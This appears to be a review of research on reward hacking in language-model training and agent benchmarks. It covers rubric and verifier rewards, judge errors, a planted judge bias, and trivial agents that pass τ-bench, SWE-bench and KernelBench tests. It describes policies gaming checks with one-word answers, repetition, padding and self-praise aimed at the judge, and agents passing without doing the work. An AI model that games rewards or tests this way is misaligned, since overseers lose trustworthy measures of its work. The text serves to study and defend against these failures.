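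Quality dropped by 2.05 points on prompts where the original model had failed the checks and the trained model passed, and by 1.26 points where both passed. In one of the latter cases, the prompt asked what a piece of Python code does and allowed no word to appear more than five times. The original model's short explanation scored 7, and the trained model's answer, "config", scored 1.

Training probably replaced paragraphs with single-word answers because single words pass the check more reliably. A paragraph that passes earns the same reward, but some paragraphs use "the" a sixth time and fail. A single word can't fail this way, so very short answers earn more on average. The results across constraint types fit this explanation, since constraints on individual words brought the largest gain in satisfaction, the largest loss of quality and much shorter answers.

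Other papers report the same trade-off. In Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments with Tülu 3 8B, training on checks raised the IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6 but lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares general answers, from 33.5 to 21.3. *QUBRIC* (2026) describes a model that reached 89.4 on IFEval after training on such checks but got worse on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended prompts.

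The damage can spread to tasks without any constraints. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two models on IFTrain and then gave them competition mathematics problems. The models increasingly opened with an answer instead of a derivation, and became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in several attempts. Each result comes from a single training run.

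### A patch that rewarded repetition

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what the reward leaves out. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y,

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x).

The checks measure the first term, which is whether the answer meets the constraints. Nothing in the reward corresponds to the second term, the answer's likelihood given the request alone. "Config" is therefore not penalized for being a very unlikely reply to someone asking what a function does.

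The obvious fix is to add the missing term. The researchers gave a bonus of 0.1 × exp(ℓ) to any answer that passed at least one check, where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the original model assigns to the answer when it sees only the request.

This opened a new loophole. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, the next repetition is easy to predict, so repetition raises the average. Qwen3-1.7B's answers became more repetitive, growing from 485 to 1,677 tokens as the share of distinct token pairs fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Quality ended at 1.91, below the 2.16 from training on the checks alone.

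The incentive was tiny. At the average likelihoods before and after training, the bonus rose from about 0.022 to 0.051, whereas passing one of two checks is worth 0.5. But when all answers in a group pass the same checks, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and GRPO magnifies that difference by dividing by the standard deviation. This is probably why the bonus had such a large effect.

### CALIF: likelihood between two bounds

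The second repair, CALIF, rewards an answer for being likely enough but not too likely. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. Yoon and colleagues calculate the average log-likelihood of both answers given the request alone, which supplies a lower bound ℓ₀ (from the constrained answer) and an upper bound ℓ₁ (from the unconstrained one). During training, a new answer with likelihood ℓ earns

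- the share of checks passed, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- the same share plus 0.1, if ℓ lies between the bounds and the answer passes at least one check
- nothing, if ℓ is above ℓ₁.

(If the bounds come out in the wrong order, there is no bonus, and answers above ℓ₁ still get nothing.)

If the bounds are −1.8 and −1.2, an answer that passes every check scores 1 at a likelihood of −5, 1.1 at −1.5 and 0 at −0.7. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, including runs with only one of the bounds.

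| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks and likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

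The answers became very short without the lower bound, and longer and worse without the upper bound. Across all five settings, CALIF reached a constraint satisfaction of 34.64 and a quality of 4.59. Quality stayed about where it was before training, but constraint satisfaction rose by 7.66 points instead of 17.95. Some of the 17.95-point gain was worthless, since it came from answers such as "config".

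A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model did not achieve the same result. On Qwen3-1.7B, the setting that restored quality to 3.98 left constraint satisfaction at 23.00, hardly above where it started. On three benchmarks that grade answers against written criteria, CALIF also beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for training on the checks alone.

The formula still has weaknesses. "Config" keeps its full reward for the check and misses only the bonus, so it would still win in a group where no other answer passes. The upper bound can also penalize good answers, because it comes from a single sample. If a constraint barely changes what the model would write, an ordinary new answer has about an even chance of landing above ℓ₁ and earning nothing. And since ℓ is an average, a mixture of repetition and nonsense could in principle fall between the bounds,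 though Yoon and colleagues report no model that exploited this.

### LIFT: putting the task into the reward

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, changed the training tasks as well as the reward. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, with a reward of 1 for passing every check and 1/256 otherwise. On held-out prompts, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. By step 390, 38% of answers scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model wrote only "China" and received the full reward.

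Tasks in the LIFT-Train training set ask for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline. When there is an outline, each constraint applies to one section, and the scoring program checks it against that section only. For instance, in a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section has to be in German, use "tournament" at least three times and explain how the championships began. Code checks the language and the keyword, and a judge checks the explanation. Following the outline counts for 10% of the reward.

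With this training, the median answer stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer under 30 words scored 0.8 or more. Documents are usually longer than chat answers, which could explain part of the difference. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also trained on a version without outlines, written like IFEval prompts, and again saw no collapse in length. The topics still differed from IFTrain's, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

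Under the paper's formula, a response that meets every formatting constraint but contains no meaningful document can score well above zero, although the paper says it would score close to zero. The 90% share covers both coded and judged checks, so if a task has equal numbers of each, formatting alone earns 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. Empty answers lose because fuller ones can earn the other 0.45, which is weaker protection than the paper describes.

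LIFT-Train also did not make the model much better at other benchmarks. IFBench rose from 27.0% to 27.8%, compared with 43.0% after training on IFTrain. On two outside benchmarks with broader criteria, LIFT-Train raised scores by 0.9 and 0.3 points, while IFTrain lowered them by 1.8 and 0.8. The judge also accepted 45 of the 78 passages that people had rejected, so a model trained for longer might learn to write passages that the judge accepts but people would reject.

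### Combining code with a judge

Adding a learned score to the checks is an older idea. For answers that passed a check, Pyatkin and colleagues added 1 to the reward if a general reward model rated the answer above a threshold, and subtracted 0.5 if the rating was lower. This brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30, losing most of the gain in constraint satisfaction. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) adds a check on whether the answer serves the user's intent. It also uses "trip wires", which monitor reward hacking without affecting the reward, much like a held-out measure.

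*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking by type of constraint. Code checks length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges everything else, such as style and content. Each part returns 1 only if the answer meets every constraint that part checks, and the reward is the average of the two. On answer pairs from a different benchmark also called IFBench, code alone identified the better answer 48.6% of the time, the judge alone 37.4% and the combination 58.1%. The judge was especially poor at counting words and keywords.

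Peng and colleagues then trained an early version of Tülu 3, from before its DPO stage, with different parts of the reward.

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench (broader constraints) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.4 | 63 |
| Code only | 74.7 | 59 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 70 |
| Code and judge | 84.5 | 72 |

Training with only coded checks as the reward raised the score on the benchmark made of coded checks and lowered it on the broader one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the code-only reward, which did not score the roughly 78% of training constraints that need a judge. The reward rose faster during training when the judge checked every constraint, possibly because a judge is easier to exploit.

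The quality of general answers did not drop as it had in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments. With the combined reward, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0. This rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model started from a much lower score than Pyatkin and colleagues' model, which ended at 21.3. The score of a second model, which already reasoned before answering, fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

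The judge also removes much of the speed that made programmatic checks attractive. Even with eight GPUs running QwQ-32B, calculating the rewards took about 80% of the time in each training step. A smaller judge trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts needed one GPU and less time, but the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval instead of 84.5.

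## Rubric sums and the trading of one criterion against another

Peng and colleagues average a coded verdict and a judged one, which is a small case of a much more common formula. For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, researchers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted sum of those verdicts. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat this sum as the basic form of a rubric reward.

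### What each criterion pays

The usual formula is

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights).

Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge decides that criterion i holds for the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, and a last step limits R to between 0 and 1.

Suppose a parent asks about a six-week-old baby with a fever, which needs urgent medical attention. An invented rubric gives 5 points for telling the parent to see a doctor at once and 1 point each for ten lesser items, such as how to take a temperature and what the baby should wear. An answer that covers the ten lesser items but never mentions a doctor scores 10/15, or 0.67. An answer that only sends the parent to hospital scores 5/15, or 0.33, so a preference oracle based on this rubric would label the dangerous answer as better. Raising the referral's weight prevents this only if that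 weight exceeds the other ten combined, and at most one criterion in a rubric can outweigh all the others combined.

Training makes compensation more likely because some criteria are much easier to meet than others. If the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, its expected reward is the weighted sum of these probabilities. The reward gained from a given increase in pᵢ therefore depends only on the criterion's weight, however hard the criterion is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training mainly in medicine, compares a correct decision about urgency with a reminder to stay hydrated. At equal weights they earn the same reward, but the decision requires clinical reasoning that the policy does not reliably have, while the reminder is one easy sentence. The paper presents this as an argument about what the formula rewards, which doesn't prove that the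 policy will learn to meet easier criteria instead of harder ones.

A scoring formula can also reward an empty answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) uses a formula that gives credit for each fault an answer avoids and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. With weights of 3, 1 and −1, an empty answer scores 0 under the usual formula and 1/5 under this one, because it avoids the fault weighted −1. This did not affect the paper's experiments, since none of its rubrics contained a negative weight.

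### Weighted ratings and checklists for images

The same trading occurs when the sum has only three terms. Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, introduced the benchmark on which Hong and colleagues tested their image generators. Its 1,000 prompts call for some knowledge of the world, such as "Einstein's favorite musical instrument". GPT-4o's three ratings of each image run from 0 to 2, and the total is

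WiScore = (0.7 × consistency + 0.2 × realism + 0.1 × aesthetic quality) / 2.

If each rating is rescaled to between 0 and 1, a 0.03 gain in consistency adds 0.021 points, which more than offsets the 0.020 lost when realism falls by 0.10. The heavy weight on consistency suits a test of knowledge, but a beautiful and realistic picture of the wrong instrument still scores 0.3, close to the 0.32 that Stable Diffusion 1.5 averages over the whole benchmark.

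The choice of weights can determine whether a total falls when some criteria get worse. When Hong and colleagues trained the larger Janus-Pro on a preference score, its aesthetic quality improved but its realism and consistency declined. The average of its three ratings fell from 0.469 to 0.452 with the WISE weights, but would have risen slightly, from 0.511 to 0.515, with equal weights.

The benchmark's overall score also lets one field of knowledge compensate for another, because it is a weighted average over six fields. According to *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), cultural prompts count for 40% and chemistry prompts for 10%, so a gain of 0.10 on culture offsets a loss of 0.40 on chemistry. Criteria can still compensate for one another at 0.89, the score that paper's own system reached. A generator with perfect consistency and aesthetic ratings would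 get the same score with a realism rating of only 0.45.

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a longer checklist, with a vision-language model trained to answer 61 yes-or-no questions about an image, or 64 about a video. The score is the sum of the weights of the questions answered "yes". The researchers fitted these weights to people's choices, using 44,000 pairs of images for the image version, instead of setting them by hand. Fitted weights may reflect people's priorities better, but a "yes" on some questions can still make up for a "no" on others, as it can with hand-set weights.

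Xu and colleagues used the video score to label pairs of clips for DPO. When they chose the clip with the higher total as the winner, 28% of winners were worse than the loser on at least one of nine dimensions, such as how well the clip matched the prompt. They then tried a stricter rule that kept a pair only if the winner was at least as good on every dimension.

| Measure | Original model | Higher total wins | Winner at least as good on every dimension |
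|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 4.303 | 4.515 | 4.573 |
| Match with the prompt | 1.733 | 1.697 | 1.766 |
| Quality | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.688 |
| Motion | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.042 |

Training on the total raised the overall score, but the videos matched their prompts less closely and had less motion. The stricter rule restored the match with the prompt but recovered less than half of the lost motion, perhaps because many pairs tied on motion. VisionReward supplied both the labels and these scores, so the table contains no held-out measure.

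### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

A rubric reward can mislead a policy because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study, published in May 2026, to distinguish these two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They compared the judges with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) used only for evaluation. On medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%.

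Every 25 training steps, they calculated what share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

The share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge. A judge that makes random mistakes will credit some criteria wrongly at every check, and these make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, are better evidence of harm. With the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the strong judge it was still rising at the end.

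Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and then grouped the descriptions. Three kinds of error were about equally common:

- partial satisfaction (36.0%), where a criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some of them
- implied content (34.6%), where the judge credits something that the answer never states
- imprecise matching (29.4%), where the judge accepts a related idea or merely the right topic.

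The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were almost the same. A better judge makes fewer of these errors but does not eliminate any one kind.

It also can't correct what the rubric omits. The panel compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. The panel's judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

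The content of the rubrics may explain this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on the judge checking that a statement was true or that something unwanted was absent. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could ramble or mislead. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

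This is a correlation from single training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest reweighting the criteria or adding penalties as a next step, but they did not train a model that way, so their study does not measure how much a more complete rubric would have helped.

### A warning signal from the policy itself

Calling three frontier judges for every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal, the self-internalization gap, that needs only the policy's own probabilities. At each check, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how likely the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in view and without it:

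gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (the same with the rubric).

If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the policy already writes much the same without the rubric as it would with it.

In all four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judges, the gap was closest to zero in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak. The training judge's scores were still at or near their highest at the end, so they gave no reason to stop.

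The signal measures how fully the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric itself is a poor guide. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but in medicine the panel rated that model's answers below the original model's when judging without a rubric. Engineers could use the gap to decide when a weak judge has stopped being useful, but they would still need a held-out measure of quality.

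### The same criteria, combined differently

Four months later, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributed much of the problem to the rubric sum. The study trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical rubrics and measured the results on HealthBench in two ways, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, like those used in training. Appropriateness is a held-out score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

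Training with the ordinary sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. The trained model's answers were about four times as long. It answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

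Length is an obvious possible cause, so the researchers trained a version with half the response limit. They also changed the weights, and in other runs they kept the wording of every criterion but had the judge combine them differently. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
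| Ordinary sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Ordinary sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Cutting the answers by 42% and using new weights hardly helped. Grading the finished models with a judge from another model family left their ranking almost unchanged. A penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning much.

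The paper's own method, ProRubric, worked better. It sorts a checklist into two to five groups that correspond to stages of a task, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group adds its combined weight to the score only if all its criteria are met. Suppose a group has three criteria, each of weight w, which the policy meets independently. If it meets each of the other two only 10% of the time, raising the probability of meeting the third increases the expected score at a rate of 3w × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.03w, compared with w in an ordinary sum. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the rate is 2.43w. The formula therefore rewards completing a group much more than meeting isolated easy criteria.

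ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. Without these clauses, appropriateness was 2.3 points lower, at 34.5, a difference about the size of the variation between runs.

The strict all-or-nothing rule was not essential. A version with partial credit for each group of criteria scored 36.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on coverage, practically the same as ProRubric. Putting every criterion into one group gave a similar appropriateness score of 36.9 but lowered coverage to 33.5. With that single group, all the answers in about two thirds of the sets GRPO compared received the same reward, so those sets provided no training signal.

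None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. Group scores are still added together, so a policy can make up for a failed group with points from another. ProRubric's answers also still averaged 9,800 characters, versus 3,000 for the untrained model. A model trained to imitate the example answers that came with the rubrics scored much higher on appropriateness, at 66.3, with coverage about equal to ProRubric's. However, its score on a multiple-choice medical exam fell from 65.2 to 59.5, while ProRubric's stayed at 65.1.

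### Where the sum did no harm

The ordinary sum did not damage every kind of answer. The researchers trained separate models for four domains and calculated how appropriateness changed in each. Two judges without a rubric also compared the trained and untrained models.

| Domain | Change in appropriateness | Untrained model preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred by GPT-5.6-luna |
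|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Appropriateness rose only in writing, where both judges almost always preferred the trained model. The paper suggests that a writing model may work additional material into the text instead of appending it, but leaves the question open. In dialogue, appropriateness fell, yet both judges still favoured the trained model overall. In science, two capable models judging without rubrics reached nearly opposite verdicts on the same comparison, so either one alone would be an unreliable held-out measure.

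### Missing criteria or addition?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the damage that remains under a strong judge to criteria missing from the rubrics, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding the criterion scores together. The grouping experiment shows that missing criteria cannot explain all of the damage, because the grouped rubric lacked the same criteria as the ordinary one and appropriateness still ended 8.9 points higher.

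That is only about a third of the 28.1 points lost. ProRubric remains 17.3 points below the untrained model, and gaps in the rubric could explain much of that difference. The failure clauses fill some of those gaps and helped only a little, but they target specific medical failures. The study did not test a general penalty for padding or irrelevance, the faults that Mahmoud and colleagues saw increase most.

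The controls also changed both the arithmetic and the question put to the judge, since ProRubric's judge reads a whole group of criteria and returns one verdict. This could hurt the method, because grouping turns simple questions into compound ones, and partial satisfaction was the most common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' sample. It could also help. A judge that gives one score for the whole checklist may mark down a rambling answer even if no criterion mentions rambling. Having the judge decide each criterion separately and multiplying the verdicts in code would isolate the effect of aggregation.

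Outside medicine, the results varied. In dialogue, scoring the unchanged checklist as a whole did nearly as well as ProRubric. In science, methods that kept the original criteria separate or merely joined them recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The wording of the criteria evidently mattered more in science.

The two explanations complement each other. A sum rises with every extra item that meets a criterion, and a rubric with few penalties deducts nothing for the padding around it. So far, experiments in medicine and dialogue support the role of aggregation, whereas the evidence for missing criteria is correlational. Adding one criterion for brevity to a sum of thirty might not achieve much anyway, since the policy could make up for failing it with points from other criteria.

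### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric itself unchanged but removes a random share of its criteria from the reward at every training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This is meant to stop a stock phrase or a tidy bulleted summary from earning points at every step.

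They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded the models' answers on HealthBench's hard subset and on ResearchQA, a science benchmark. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, which has eight billion parameters.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
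|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have helped more, since its best score of 67.5 is about ten points above the late average of the best dropout run. Finding the peak requires a second judge or a signal such as the self-internalization gap, so dropout may still be useful to a team that has neither.

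The smaller models benefited too, though less consistently. For the smallest, dropping half the criteria made no difference in medicine. On the largest model, dropping 60% gave a slightly lower late average than dropping none. Another method, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. It did worse than the ordinary sum, with a late average of 27.0 in medicine. The researchers suspect that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

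Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If a rubric states the same requirement three times and each copy independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which raises that chance to 50%, and scores from the stronger judge improved further in both domains at every model size.

Dropout still lets strength on one criterion compensate for weakness on another. The paper's own analysis shows that each criterion keeps its share of the reward when averaged over many random selections, and dropout adds noise. This noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. It could discourage gaming that criterion, but it could equally affect an answer that stands out because it alone gives the urgent referral. The evaluation also relied on rubrics,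 so it provides little evidence about faults that rubrics leave out.

### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method that repairs rubrics, mainly by closing gaps in them, before any policy trains on them. One language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If the answer gets full marks and a second model confirms that it has a serious fault, a third revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

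In one example, the original rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only for Paris. It therefore gave full marks to an answer that also placed the city in Asia, while the repaired rubric caught the error.

RubricArmor tests its rubrics by scoring pairs of answers with known preferences. Its rubrics picked the better answer 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer. The number of criteria hardly grew, so longer checklists do not explain the gain.

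They then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. The gains ranged from large to modest. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.6% to 24.3% for a three-billion-parameter policy, and from 40.0% to 42.4% for Qwen3-4B. The lead also held on the measures that adjust for length and style, which suggests that the policies weren't just writing longer or more heavily formatted answers. This evidence about reward hacking is indirect, because the main results don't track the reward and a held-out measure during training to see whether they diverge.

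RubricArmor counts an attack as successful only if the bad answer receives full marks, so it misses bad answers that make up for a failed criterion by meeting others. An answer about a baby's fever that covers ten lesser points but fails one criterion by omitting the referral would not count, even if it outscored every safe answer the policy could write. Extending the search to bad answers that outscore good ones would cover this case.

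### Planting a bias in the judge

Research on judge errors is difficult because nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a bias of their own. Their training environment, CHERRL, calculates

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b,

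where b is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features are particular words, a set format, phrases of blessing and praise for the answer itself. This is compensation by design, since an answer that praises itself can lose up to half a point of quality and come out no worse. The researchers know both terms, so they can see when the total and the ordinary score separate.

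They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, and the model exploited the bias in six of the eight cases. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. Within each dataset, it began sooner for features that had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones early in training. Ordinary learning probably made those features more common, which gave the policy more chances to encounter the bonus. Self-praise, which had been more common in bad answers, was the last feature the model exploited on both datasets.

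In some runs, planted biases erased most or all of the benefit of training. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the model's score there from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, training lowered the score to 36.1, and with a bonus for blessings it left the score at 43.2.

CHERRL also provides a test for methods that detect reward hacking from training logs. Its detection agent reads prompts, answers and total scores, but not the two separate score terms, and estimates when the exploitation began. The better version of the agent found all six cases, and its estimates missed the reference intervals by a total of 11 steps. Two simpler monitors that read the logs step by step each missed three cases. All six runs contained an exploit, so the results give no false-alarm rate. Real judges also have several overlapping biases instead of one large planted bonus. Engineers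 can use the agent to decide when to inspect a run, but they still have to find a better reward themselves.

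## End-state and string checks in agent benchmarks

When an agent changes a booking or repairs a program, code can inspect the result, so a benchmark can often score the agent without a rubric. The scoring program may compare the final state of a database with a target, look for a required string in the agent's reply, or run tests on the code the agent wrote. Many benchmarks combine several of these checks.

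### How τ-bench scores a conversation

τ-bench, a benchmark from 2024, tests customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to it, follows a written company policy and uses tools to read and change a database. The score for one task is

R = D × C.

D is 1 if the final database matches the target and 0 if it doesn't. C is 1 if the agent's replies contain every string the task requires, such as a price, or if the task requires none.

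The target state comes from a correct sequence of tool calls, but any other route to that state also counts. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Matter of TASTE* that end-state scoring is appealing because a conversation can reach the right result in many ways. However, the score doesn't measure how efficiently the agent worked or how it treated the customer.

Researchers also differ over which checks to count. Keren and colleagues count only the final database check, and note that the main reward for most tasks leaves out the communication check. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) requires both checks for airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. So two papers can report success rates on the same tasks using different formulas.

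### Passing by doing nothing

Some τ-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse. A refusal leaves the database unchanged, so the database check D is 1 even if the agent does nothing. If the task requires no string, the string check C is also 1.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested a do-nothing agent on τ-bench that returned immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks. τ-bench also reports the share of tasks that an agent completes in all k attempts, which is meant to expose unreliable agents. The do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks for any k because it does the same thing every time.

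A second trivial agent, which output all the data, passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks. The additional passes came from one airline task and about four retail tasks in which the database stays unchanged but the reply must contain a string from it. One required string was "4", which any large dump of data will contain.

Zhu and colleagues describe these results as overestimates of 38% and 40%, which is too strong for most real agents. An agent that looks up the ticket and correctly refuses earns the same passes legitimately, so doing nothing could add at most 38 points to its airline score. The loophole would matter more in training, where an agent that completes 30% of the airline tasks could gain eight points by learning to do nothing, though Zhu and colleagues did not train an agent to test this.

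### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues judge a benchmark by two conditions. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means the scoring program returns a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. A score is good evidence of ability only when both conditions hold.

Task validity and outcome validity can be hard to separate. The paper classes the do-nothing agent's passes as a failure of task validity, because the agent passes without knowing any ticket rules. The paper also lists them under outcome validity, because the target state is so simple that an agent can match it by doing nothing.

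The researchers turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, with a third part on how benchmarks report their results. They applied it to ten widely used benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, with outcome validity in seven and with reporting in all ten. Only GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, had published a result for anything like a trivial policy, which in its case was a search engine. Running a do-nothing agent takes very little effort and would have exposed the problem in τ-bench before its release.

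### Tests that miss mistakes

SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real bug report and runs unit tests, short programs that check particular functions, on the agent's repair. In one task, a plotting library has to fit a curve to data with missing values. The test contains only rows in which x and y are both missing, so an incorrect repair that removed missing values from x and y separately passed. If x is missing in one row and y in another, that repair leaves two lists of equal length but pairs some x values with y values from other rows. According to earlier work cited by Zhu and colleagues, wrong repairs can pass in about 5% of the tasks, and correcting for this changes 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions.

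KernelBench tests the writing of fast kernels, which are programs that run on graphics processors. It compares each kernel's output with a reference program's output on random inputs. The input values vary, but the shape of the data and its layout in memory stay the same, so a kernel that works for only one shape and layout can pass. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write extra tests, checked these by hand and ran them on kernels from an earlier project. They found that the original tests had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

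Some of KernelBench's inputs can't reveal an error. One task calculates mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns n numbers into n positive shares that add up to 1, so their mean is 1/n for any x. A kernel that ignored its input and returned 1/n would pass every test without doing any of the work the benchmark is meant to time.

The errors in WebArena, which tests agents on websites, were smaller, with overestimates of 1.4% to 5.2%. Its string check accepts a correct answer surrounded by irrelevant material, and its judge accepts an empty reply when the expected answer is "N/A". The judge also accepted an answer of 45 minutes for a walk and 8 minutes for a drive when the correct total was 63 minutes.

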